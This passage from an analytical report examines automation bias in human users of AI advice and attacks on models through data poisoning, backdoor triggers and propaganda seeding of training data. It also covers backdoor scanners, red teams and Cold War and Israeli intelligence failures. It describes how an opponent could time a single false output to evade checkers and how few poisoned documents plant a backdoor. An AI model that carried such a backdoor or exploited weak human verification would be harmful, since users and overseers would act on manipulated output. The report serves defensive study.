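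*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies in which people could have verified the automation or done the task without it. Kahn and colleagues quote the review as finding that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was "constantly highly accurate" than with automation whose accuracy varied. Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice was complicated to verify. Researchers had mostly believed that it occurs only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera caution that studies report automation bias in very different ways, and that few tested whether it was significant compared with a control condition.

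An opponent could benefit if people check a more accurate system less often, as an invented example shows. System A makes 10 errors in every 100 forecasts, and its users check half of its forecasts. System B makes 1 error in 100, and its users check a tenth. If checking a forecast always reveals any error, A's users miss 5 errors per 100 forecasts and B's users miss only 0.9, so B is the better system as long as errors are accidental. But if an opponent can cause one wrong forecast on a night of its choosing, A's users have a 50 percent chance of catching it, compared with 10 percent for B's users.

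*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

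The experiment follows the same order of events as Ahmadi and colleagues' pool shark example. But every group of radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the damage.

People can also miss a danger because the software didn't warn them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that participants overlooked prescribing errors when the software didn't flag them, and acted on incorrect alerts. Correct alerts greatly reduced errors. In Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, 120 medical students wrote simulated prescriptions. They checked less when the software helped them, and when the software was wrong, they made more errors when they checked less.

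The aircraft and drone experiments didn't measure missed dangers. Missed dangers matter for the conflict warning systems in the previous section because an attacker that hides its preparations is trying to prevent an alarm.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

One proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. A study of X-ray diagnosis, reported in The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?*, suggests why this might help. The researchers thought that doctors who received an AI's diagnosis tested whether it was right instead of searching for the original evidence.

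Participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments answered before seeing the advice. Those in the drone experiment still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, so answering first is not enough to prevent overtrust. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether answering first helped at all. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures to make people think more analytically reduced overtrust, but its task was planning healthy meals.

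An early answer is also useful as a record. In the drone experiment, the first answers were more accurate than the final ones. An intelligence staff could write down each analyst's forecast before showing them the software's, then ask someone else to examine the cases where the two differ most.

Independent evidence should help too, if people use it. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, however, says that the remedies tested so far, including those that focus on verification, have had little success. Being able to check an output evidently doesn't ensure that people will do it. *Check the box!*, a study of software that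 helps select job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the software's output affected the quality of their decisions.

The evidence also has to be independent of whatever misled the software. If Red has parked empty tankers at the northern depot, a new photograph of the depot will seem to confirm the model's forecast, because the tankers are there. Fresh tyre tracks on the southern road would be a better check, since Red would have to fake those separately.

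The evidence on training and expertise is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Five of the nine that did recruited people through an online marketplace for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were reading mammograms, which is part of their job, and even the most experienced made many more errors when the suggestion was wrong.

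AI-Rx, a newsletter on medical AI, describes a trial in which physicians who had received training in AI diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. Those who got sound suggestions scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent. Both groups had received the training, so the trial shows that the errors lowered scores despite the training, but it doesn't show whether the training reduced their effect.

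Telling people how thoroughly a system has been tested can also change how much they rely on it. In Kahn and colleagues' study, cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. The young people in the comparison group changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. In the full survey of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found that the description made a small difference, mainly among people who already trusted AI.

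Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible outside the laboratory, but it couldn't improve their accuracy here, because the supposedly well-tested advisers were wrong just as often. A real test record is normally of some use, but only as evidence about the conditions tested. If Red changes its behaviour or corrupts the model afterwards, Blue's officers will still see the same favourable record.

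*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews several other measures, including making users accountable for their decisions, updating the confidence level shown with each output, and giving information instead of a recommendation. Probasco and colleagues propose wording for forecasts of unrest that does the last of these.

An organisation that tries any of these measures has to test whether it works, because users' own accounts of whether they check the advice are not reliable enough. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned a robot adviser's understanding of morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. People may doubt a machine's moral judgement more than its ability to recognise objects. But they may also not notice, or not want to admit, how much it influences them.

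### Errors that an opponent would choose

In all of these experiments, chance or the researchers determined which advice was wrong. Nobody was trying to get a false output past the people checking it, so the results may not show how well people detect manipulation.

In the drone experiment, people gave in to the machine's advice mostly when they were unsure. An opponent that could cause only one wrong output would therefore wait until the evidence was unclear or the staff had no time to look at it. It would also try to tamper with whatever the staff might use to check the output. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could see from the picture that the advice was wrong, but a real enemy might disguise the aircraft's tail as well as deceive the software.

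The safest false forecast for Red is probably one that Blue's officers already believe. Participants in the drone experiment kept their answers about 98 percent of the time when the robot agreed with them. If Blue's officers expect the convoy to go north and Red makes the model output "north" too, they will see no disagreement that might prompt them to check again. Comparing the analysts' forecasts with the software's would not reveal the problem.

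Errors were also far more common in these experiments than a manipulated output would be in practice. About half of the aircraft advice and 12 of the 40 later mammogram suggestions were wrong. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people would check less if errors were rare. To test this directly with one false output in 1,000, researchers would need about 100,000 readings to see how people respond to 100 false ones.

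A more relevant experiment would give a red team a copy of the software and ask it to get a false forecast past trained staff. The researchers would mix its attempts with ordinary faults and correct outputs, then compare how often the staff caught each kind of error and count the correct outputs they rejected. Researchers have begun to test something similar with people who read the output of poisoned models. The experiment should also let the red team see which attempts failed and try again, as KataGo's attackers could.

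## Manipulated models and data, and what testing finds

Each way of tampering with a model's forecast leaves evidence in a different place. Data poisoning leaves false records in the training data, where someone could find them before training begins. Once training is over, a backdoor exists only as a pattern among the model's numerical weights. A deceptive input changes neither the data nor the model, so someone could inspect the software and find nothing wrong. For example, a printed pattern on a vehicle's roof may cause an image classifier to miss the vehicle, and a decoy tank may cause it to detect a tank that isn't there.

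### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. If so, large models would be fairly safe, because most attackers could not plant 0.1 percent of so much training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

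The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents taught a model to write gibberish after a particular phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

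The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the backdoor worked about as well as before.

If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents, defenders can calculate how much a filter would help. Suppose the attack needs 250 documents to get through, and the filter removes 99 percent of planted documents before training. The attacker then has to plant 25,000, which takes more work and gives investigators more to find. The filter can also be overcautious, because false alarms do much less harm here than in conflict warning. If it discards one harmless page in 1,000 from a collection of two billion, the developer loses two million pages and will hardly miss them.

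The study does not show that 250 documents could corrupt a real intelligence tool. Gibberish is simple to teach and easy for a user to notice, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether subtler behaviour would take more documents. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Their largest model is also small by current standards.

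### Programmers with a poisoned assistant

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues poisoned a coding assistant and watched 30 professional developers complete three short tasks. Ten developers had a version that wrote code from a description in English, ten had a version that completed lines they had begun, and ten had no AI tool. The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up the internet address of a website. The assistant's suggestions worked but contained well-known security flaws, and nobody told the developers about the poisoning.

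The table shows the share of developers whose finished code had each flaw and, in brackets, the share who took the flaw from the poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | Code from a description | Line completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database open to attack | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
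| System command open to attack | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers who described what they wanted accepted the planted flaws 33 out of 40 times, compared with 13 out of 40 for those who used line completion.

It is harder to tell how much damage the poisoning did. In the database task, nine of the ten developers without a tool made the same kind of mistake. The experiment also had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so the gap between the groups combines the effect of the poisoning with the effect of using an assistant. Unpoisoned assistants write insecure code too. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which about 40 percent of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable.

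Developers in the study seldom caught a planted flaw. Those who used the description tool mostly checked that the code ran and gave the right output, which it did. Security experts were no better. All eight experts with a poisoned tool ended up with an insecure encryption key, though most knew about such problems and some suspected that the study was about security. They said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. With only four experts in each group, the experiment could not have detected a modest advantage.

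The developers who avoided the flaws often did not notice anything wrong. Most people with line completion first searched the web and copied examples that happened to be secure. One developer with the description tool ignored it for the website task and wrote secure code herself. She said that if she started with the tool, she would stop considering other solutions. Her account is only one person's, but it gives some support for having analysts commit to a forecast before they see the software's.

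### Medical advice from a poisoned model

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Corrupting 0.001 percent of the data with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of harmful output. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase in harmful responses at 4.8 percent. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2024 study of a breast cancer model, likewise found that the usual measures could barely distinguish a poisoned model from a clean one.

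Clinicians in Alber and colleagues' study marked harmful outputs without knowing which model had produced them. Because the study used their judgments to define harm, it can't show how often clinicians overlook harmful advice. The clinicians were also looking for harmful advice, unlike a doctor who consults a model for an answer in a busy clinic.

The researchers automatically checked the outputs against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team's leader works, reports that this check caught 91.9 percent of the malicious content. About a fifth of its alarms were false, and that share would be higher wherever harmful content is rarer than it was in the test. Because the check compared each statement with a source the attacker had not altered, it could catch errors that the standard tests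 missed.

Intelligence staffs could use a similar database for settled facts, such as a missile's range or the name of a unit's commander. It would not help with a forecast of intent, because there is no established fact to compare the forecast with. The programmers could have found the flaws by reading the code, but staffs cannot tell from the output "north, 90 percent" whether someone has poisoned Blue's log.

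The programmers' way of checking probably does apply to analysts. The programmers asked whether the code worked, and an analyst in a hurry might ask only whether a forecast is plausible and fits the latest reports, which would let a well-chosen false forecast through.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English-language sites has fewer than a thousand visitors a month. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, researchers from the project argue that the articles may be meant mainly for software rather than people, a tactic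 they call "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from a Moscow-based network for *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The next month, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025) and found that they repeated false claims much less often. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a third test, run with NewsGuard on newer claims from Russia, China and Iran.

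| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | NPR, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 | 30 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 | 180 |
| Types of prompt | Neutral, leading, malicious | Five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure claims | Neutral, leading |
| Result | 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it, 18% gave no answer | 5% supported the claim | About three quarters refuted the claim |

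The choice of prompts explains much of the difference between the two 2025 results. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malicious, meaning they asked for misinformation and sometimes included instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. Six of the ten chatbots also accepted the false premise of a question that wasn't malicious, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" But the overall rate would have been 33 percent if the chatbots had obeyed all 150 malicious prompts and resisted everything else, so a single figure for all three types of prompt can't show how often an ordinary user would get a false answer.

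In Alyukov and colleagues' test, chatbots also linked to Pravda sites more often when asked about obscure claims. Of the 34 responses with such links, 20 came from prompts about obscure claims (12.5 percent of responses to those prompts) and 14 from NewsGuard's prompts (about 9 percent). None came from prompts about the three widely debunked claims. Most responses with links treated the claims as unverified or disputed, and only four used Pravda to support a false claim.

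The prompts can't explain the whole gap, though. The five that Alyukov and colleagues took from NewsGuard produced 160 responses. Even if all 21 false answers in the study were among them, the rate would be only 13 percent. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and it counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim, even with a warning attached. By the time of the second test, NewsGuard's examples had been public for more than six weeks, so companies had time to correct them.

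Publishing a test question can make it less useful for later tests. UTS (2025), an Australian university, reported in November that ChatGPT and Copilot had rejected two of NewsGuard's false claims in an informal check. After NPR told Microsoft which searches had produced bad AI summaries, those searches stopped producing summaries. A chatbot can therefore improve on published questions without becoming more reliable on new ones. Defenders of Go programs had the same problem when they trained the programs against a known attack.

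Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the Pravda links mostly result from "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than from successful grooming. Their evidence doesn't clearly separate the two explanations. They expected grooming to produce Pravda links across many types of question, but a manipulator gains most where no reliable source competes, so deliberate grooming would also show up mainly on obscure subjects. They acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. Telling the two explanations apart would require evidence about the network's plans, or about how its articles affect a model when reliable sources are equally scarce.

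The wording of a question can also affect a chatbot's answer. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of chatbot responses cited sources linked to the Russian state, and that they did so more often when the question was slanted in Russia's favour. An analyst whose question reflects an existing suspicion may therefore get a less reliable answer than a colleague who asks neutrally.

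NPR also ran the same queries through ordinary search engines. The chatbots left false claims entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above the results did so more often. A chatbot that is sometimes wrong may still be better than what the user would otherwise have read.

### False articles in training data

All three tests used chatbots that could search the web. A company can block unreliable websites from its chatbot's searches without changing the model, but it has to keep updating the block list because the network keeps adding new addresses. False articles in the training data are harder to remove.

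*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a small fraction of its billions of pages. DFRLab couldn't test whether models had learned from these articles because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, has no training data from after December 2023, and most Pravda articles are newer.

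It could test older material. When given the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the text almost word for word. But it did not reproduce articles from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the Common Crawl archive. Developers filter pages and remove duplicates before training, so a page in the archive may never reach a given model. And a model that can recite an RT article won't necessarily present the article's claims as true when someone asks about them.

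DFRLab cites the 250-document result and writes that only full retraining can repair a model that has absorbed harmful content. The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim. Its documents taught models to respond to a rare phrase that had no other learned meaning, and further training on clean data weakened one such backdoor. Unlike that phrase, a false article about a famous event has to compete with all the accurate ones in the training data.

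On many intelligence questions, there are few accurate articles to counter false ones. Hardly anyone outside Red's army writes about which road its convoys use, and Red can publish whatever it likes about them. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, cited by NPR, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The results on obscure claims are therefore a better guide to intelligence work than the low overall rate of 5 percent.

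### Why random testing misses a trigger

Souly and colleagues could measure their backdoor easily because they knew the trigger. An army that buys or inherits a model doesn't know whether it has one. Suppose that one input in a million contains the trigger, and that the army tries 10,000 random inputs. The chance that at least one of them contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

To have a 95 percent chance of finding an error that affects one input in a million, the army would need about three million tests. If 10,000 tests reveal no errors, the army can be 95 percent confident only that errors affect fewer than about three inputs in 10,000.

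A test can include the trigger and still miss the backdoor. Suppose a tester happens to choose a scene with a yellow water truck at the crossroads, and the other signs also point north. The backdoor makes the model output "north", but a sound model would do the same, so the tester sees nothing unusual. The test reveals the backdoor only if the other signs point south.

A low error rate on random inputs would also provide little assurance, because Red can park the truck at the crossroads on the night when an error would matter most. A test score that predicts the number of accidental errors quite well may therefore provide almost no information about manipulation.

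### Directed search and backdoor scanners

A directed search uses the result of each test to choose the next one. Suppose the trigger is a particular combination of 20 details in a scene, each either present or absent. There are about 1.05 million combinations (2²⁰), so 10,000 random tests would again have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. But if the model's confidence in "north" rises slightly with each correct detail, the tester can find the trigger in 21 tests by starting with any scene, changing one detail at a time and keeping each change that raises the confidence.

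If the confidence stays the same until all 20 details are right, it can't guide the tester's search. Some backdoors may behave almost this way. In Souly and colleagues' smaller experiments, the models mostly behaved normally when given a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a search that looked only at the outputs would have had few clues.

Looking inside the model can reveal more. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for language models whose weights are available. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tries the fragments as possible triggers and looks for characteristic changes in the model's outputs and internal activity. Unlike Souly and colleagues, the researchers found that incomplete or altered triggers often still worked, which makes the search easier.

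The scanner identified 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that always produced the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is much better than random testing could do, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 percent would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so it cannot examine a commercial model that an army only reaches over the internet. A planted forecast might be harder to recognise than a fixed output, since a forecast such as "north" is one of the model's normal answers.

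An opponent who knows how a scanner works can try to build a backdoor that avoids it. Research on deceptive inputs suggests this could work. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 published defences by studying each one and designing an attack for it, instead of running the same standard attacks on all of them. The defences' designers had already tried to test them against attackers who adapt.

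### Red teams in defence

The US military has sponsored work on such defences for years. DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) sought defences that would work against many kinds of attack at once. Its researchers released a public testbed, Armory, where others can run attacks and defences under the same conditions, which makes results easier to compare. But a defence that does well against every attack in a testbed may still fail against a new one, just as the Go program KataGo lost to a new kind of attack after years of strong play.

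In 2025, DARPA began a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). It aims to set up a red team that can attack AI-enabled military systems in realistic conditions. Such a team could test sensors, software and operators together, and find out whether soldiers notice a manipulated output. The results for particular systems will probably remain secret, since an opponent could learn from them where to attack.

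The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced in January 2025 that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested three language models for use in military medicine. The models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice, and the participants reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. These reports are useful for fixing the models, but they don't show what share of all the weaknesses the participants found, and the exercise did not involve models that someone had secretly corrupted.

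Two teams that work separately could compare their findings to estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 40, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the weaknesses, there are about 100 in total. Together the teams found 58, so about 42 are still unknown.

This estimate assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. A planted backdoor would be among the hardest to find. An organisation could test whether the red team would find one by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model.

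### Independent sources and records of origin

An independent source can reveal a false forecast even if nobody finds the trigger. Suppose Blue has microphones along the southern road that detect 80 percent of convoys. If a backdoor makes the model output "north" on a night when the trucks go south, the microphones will still detect the trucks four times out of five, unless Red has found a way to silence them. The detection may come too late to move the ambush, but Blue would know that something was wrong with the model.

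Blue would lose this protection if it fed the microphones' reports into the model and showed its officers only the final forecast, because the backdoor would override those reports along with all the other signs. At least one source therefore has to reach the officers without passing through the model.

A second model can check the first only to the extent that it learned from different data. Two language models from different companies may both have trained on pages from Common Crawl, including the same planted ones, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems. Citations need checking too. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources.

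Records of where data came from also make false entries easier to find and remove. Suppose every entry in Blue's log names the patrol that made it and links to the original photograph. The false entries about the water truck would then have either no photographs or forged ones. Once Blue found one false entry, it could remove everything from the same user account and refit the model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends similar checks on documents that a system retrieves while it is in use, because these can contain hidden instructions that change what the model does.

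These records show who made an observation and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether Red was behaving naturally at the time. If Red had staged the scene with the yellow truck instead of forging entries, the patrols' reports would be accurate and their photographs genuine, and an audit of the log would find nothing to remove.

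## Case reports from intelligence and war

Since the Cold War, armies and intelligence services have used software to warn of attacks and pick out targets, and some of the failures are now public. Unlike most of the experiments, these cases involved trained operators and enemies with a reason to deceive them. But nobody can rerun the cases with different forecasts.

### The KGB's forecast of a nuclear attack

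In 1979, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began running a computer model to warn of a surprise American nuclear attack. The main public source on the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board report that the US government partly declassified in 2015.

The model, called VRYAN, held 40,000 weighted items of data, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures. The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it. KGB experts thought their country was safe from attack at a rating of 60 but would have preferred 70. By 1984 the rating had fallen to 45, and they regarded 40 as the critical threshold.

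These ratings measured capability. To infer intent from them, KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. There had been no nuclear attacks on a nuclear power, so the analysts had no cases for testing this assumption or choosing the threshold of 40. The most relevant evidence counted against the assumption. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them against the Soviet Union. More data on budgets and currency reserves could make the rating more precise, but the analysts still could not tell from it whether a low rating made an attack likely.

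The Board suggests the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The Board could not establish how much the ratings influenced the Politburo, the country's top decision-making body, and found no evidence that the Politburo based any contingency plans on them.

Soviet intelligence also watched for direct signs of an attack, in a programme known as RYAN. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents translated files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which helped the KGB. They include a KGB catalogue of 292 signs, some concerning activity around government buildings in Washington, including the White House car park. Officers also had instructions to check how much blood the blood banks held and to watch the heads of churches and banks. A few signs, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet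 side itself would have prepared for war.

By 1986, the Stasi could cover 226 of the 292 signs to some degree. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no indication in the files that either service had ranked the signs, weighted them or decided how many would mean an attack was coming. The weights in the computer model apparently applied only to national strength.

A long list without such a rule will almost always contain something alarming. Suppose each of the 226 signs has a 1 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one appears is

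1 − 0.99^226 ≈ 90%

Real signs are not independent either. A large military exercise can produce many of them in the same week.

The KGB also distorted its own data. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, described a "vicious circle" in which Moscow required its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it, then took alarm at the reports and demanded more. American agencies may have made this worse by accident. According to the FBI, some documents that these agencies fed to the Soviets through double agents could have suggested that the United States was preparing to strike first.

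### Whether the forecast nearly caused a war

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. The exercise and the larger manoeuvres around it matched several signs in the catalogue, although NATO did not intend to attack. NATO flew 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence, and officers moved to an alternate headquarters and used a new format for nuclear messages.

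The Board concluded that some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike, possibly under cover of an exercise. It also reported that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Fischer (1997), in a study for the CIA, also thought genuine fear explained Soviet behaviour better than propaganda did.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles argues that Able Archer did not bring the world close to nuclear war and that RYAN was still "far from operational" at the time. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* notes that, in his account, the alert in East Germany and Poland had ended before the exercise began.

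The Stasi files partly support Miles. The KGB did not create its RYAN division until July 1984, and it had filled only 50 of the division's 300 posts when it briefed the East Germans. The Stasi began systematic collection in 1985. But KGB headquarters had sent its London office a list of 20 tasks in February 1983, so some monitoring had already begun. Yuri Andropov, who launched the alert as KGB chairman and later led the Soviet Union, privately told the East German security minister in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. The evidence that the KGB used a poor method to forecast an attack is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the forecast nearly caused a war.

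Several insiders had doubts about the programme. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, considered it a burdensome waste of time and was sceptical about the planned computer systems. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, worried in 1984 about being deceived by the signs. Vadim Bakatin, the last KGB chairman, said the programme amounted to regular reports that nobody was planning to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. The KGB was nevertheless still compiling monthly reports in 1989, as the Cold War was ending.

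In two estimates in 1984, American analysts stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought this was far too confident, because the United States knew little about how Soviet leaders made decisions. That June, the US intelligence officer responsible for warning had collected much of the contrary evidence in a memo, but the second estimate, in August, repeated the conclusion in almost the same words.

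The Board recommended setting out each plausible explanation and giving it two weights, one for its probability and one for the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that the Soviet fear is real. Dismissing a real fear would do 100 units of harm, and taking propaganda seriously would do 5. The expected harm is then 0.2 × 100 = 20 units from dismissing the fear and 0.8 × 5 = 4 units from taking it seriously. The government should therefore be careful with its exercises even though the fear is probably not real. The harm figures are guesses, but with these figures the conclusion holds for any probability above about 5 percent, so the analysts would not need a precise forecast.

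### October 1973 and the limits of an AI "oracle"

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The head of Israeli military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had been sure that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal. His staff believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Egypt massed its troops at the canal under cover of an exercise similar to ones it had held before. In early October, a junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that this exercise might be hiding preparations for war, but his superior did not pass the warning on.

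Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that AI cannot solve the problem of Zeira's certainty, because a better forecast is no use to someone who has already made up their mind. His other main objection is that models learn from the past. In 1962, the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

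The 1973 case supports his point about closed minds, but it can't show what software would have forecast. A model trained on the earlier Egyptian exercises might have predicted another exercise, while one built without the Israeli theory about aircraft and missiles might have given more weight to the troops at the canal. Zeira also had some reason to be confident, since Israel had responded to similar signs with a costly partial mobilisation in the spring of 1973 and no attack had followed.

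Brenner also cites a paradox named after the historian Michael Handel. A very risky attack seems unlikely, so the defender prepares less for it, which makes it less risky. In the convoy example, if Blue decides that Red will never use the bad southern road and leaves it unguarded, the road becomes safe for a Red commander who is willing to lose a few trucks. An analyst can allow for this, but the same reasoning would apply to every other unlikely attack, and Blue can't guard against them all.

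### What Israel's inquiries found about October 2023

Almost exactly 50 years later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. The Israeli military and the security service Shin Bet investigated their own failures and published summaries in early 2025.

The Israeli military had believed that Israel was deterring Hamas and that Hamas preferred calm and economic benefits to a large war. Hamas's behavior seemed to support this. It had allowed Gazans to take jobs in Israel and had stayed out of the fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, another Gazan group, in 2022 and 2023. The military thought a raid might cross the border at up to eight points, but Hamas used about 60 routes.

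Israel obtained a version of Hamas's plan for the October 7, 2023 attack more than a year in advance, but officers judged that Hamas could not carry it out. In July 2023, an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary, The New York Times reported. Hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. Senior officers discussed the signs overnight but did not expect a large attack that morning.

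The plan was unusually good evidence of Hamas's intent, but officers discounted it because they underestimated Hamas's capability. Their low estimate also reinforced their belief that Hamas didn't intend to invade, since an enemy has little reason to attempt an invasion it can't carry out.

It is harder to say how much of Hamas's earlier restraint was deception. Hamas may have stayed out of the fighting to mislead Israel, or because it was not ready. Either reason would have produced the same record, and a model trained on that record would have treated the restraint as evidence of caution. The inquiries mainly describe errors of human judgement, so they are not direct evidence about forecasting software. The military and Shin Bet were also investigating themselves. The military did not examine the decisions of Israel's political leaders, but Shin Bet's summary listed the government's policy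 of keeping Gaza quiet and the flow of money from Qatar among the causes of Hamas's build-up.

### Decoys and deception in Ukraine

In *The Future of Deception in War*, Ryan and Singer (2025) distinguish deception that aims to make the enemy less certain, by adding confusing signs, from deception that aims to make the enemy more certain of something false.

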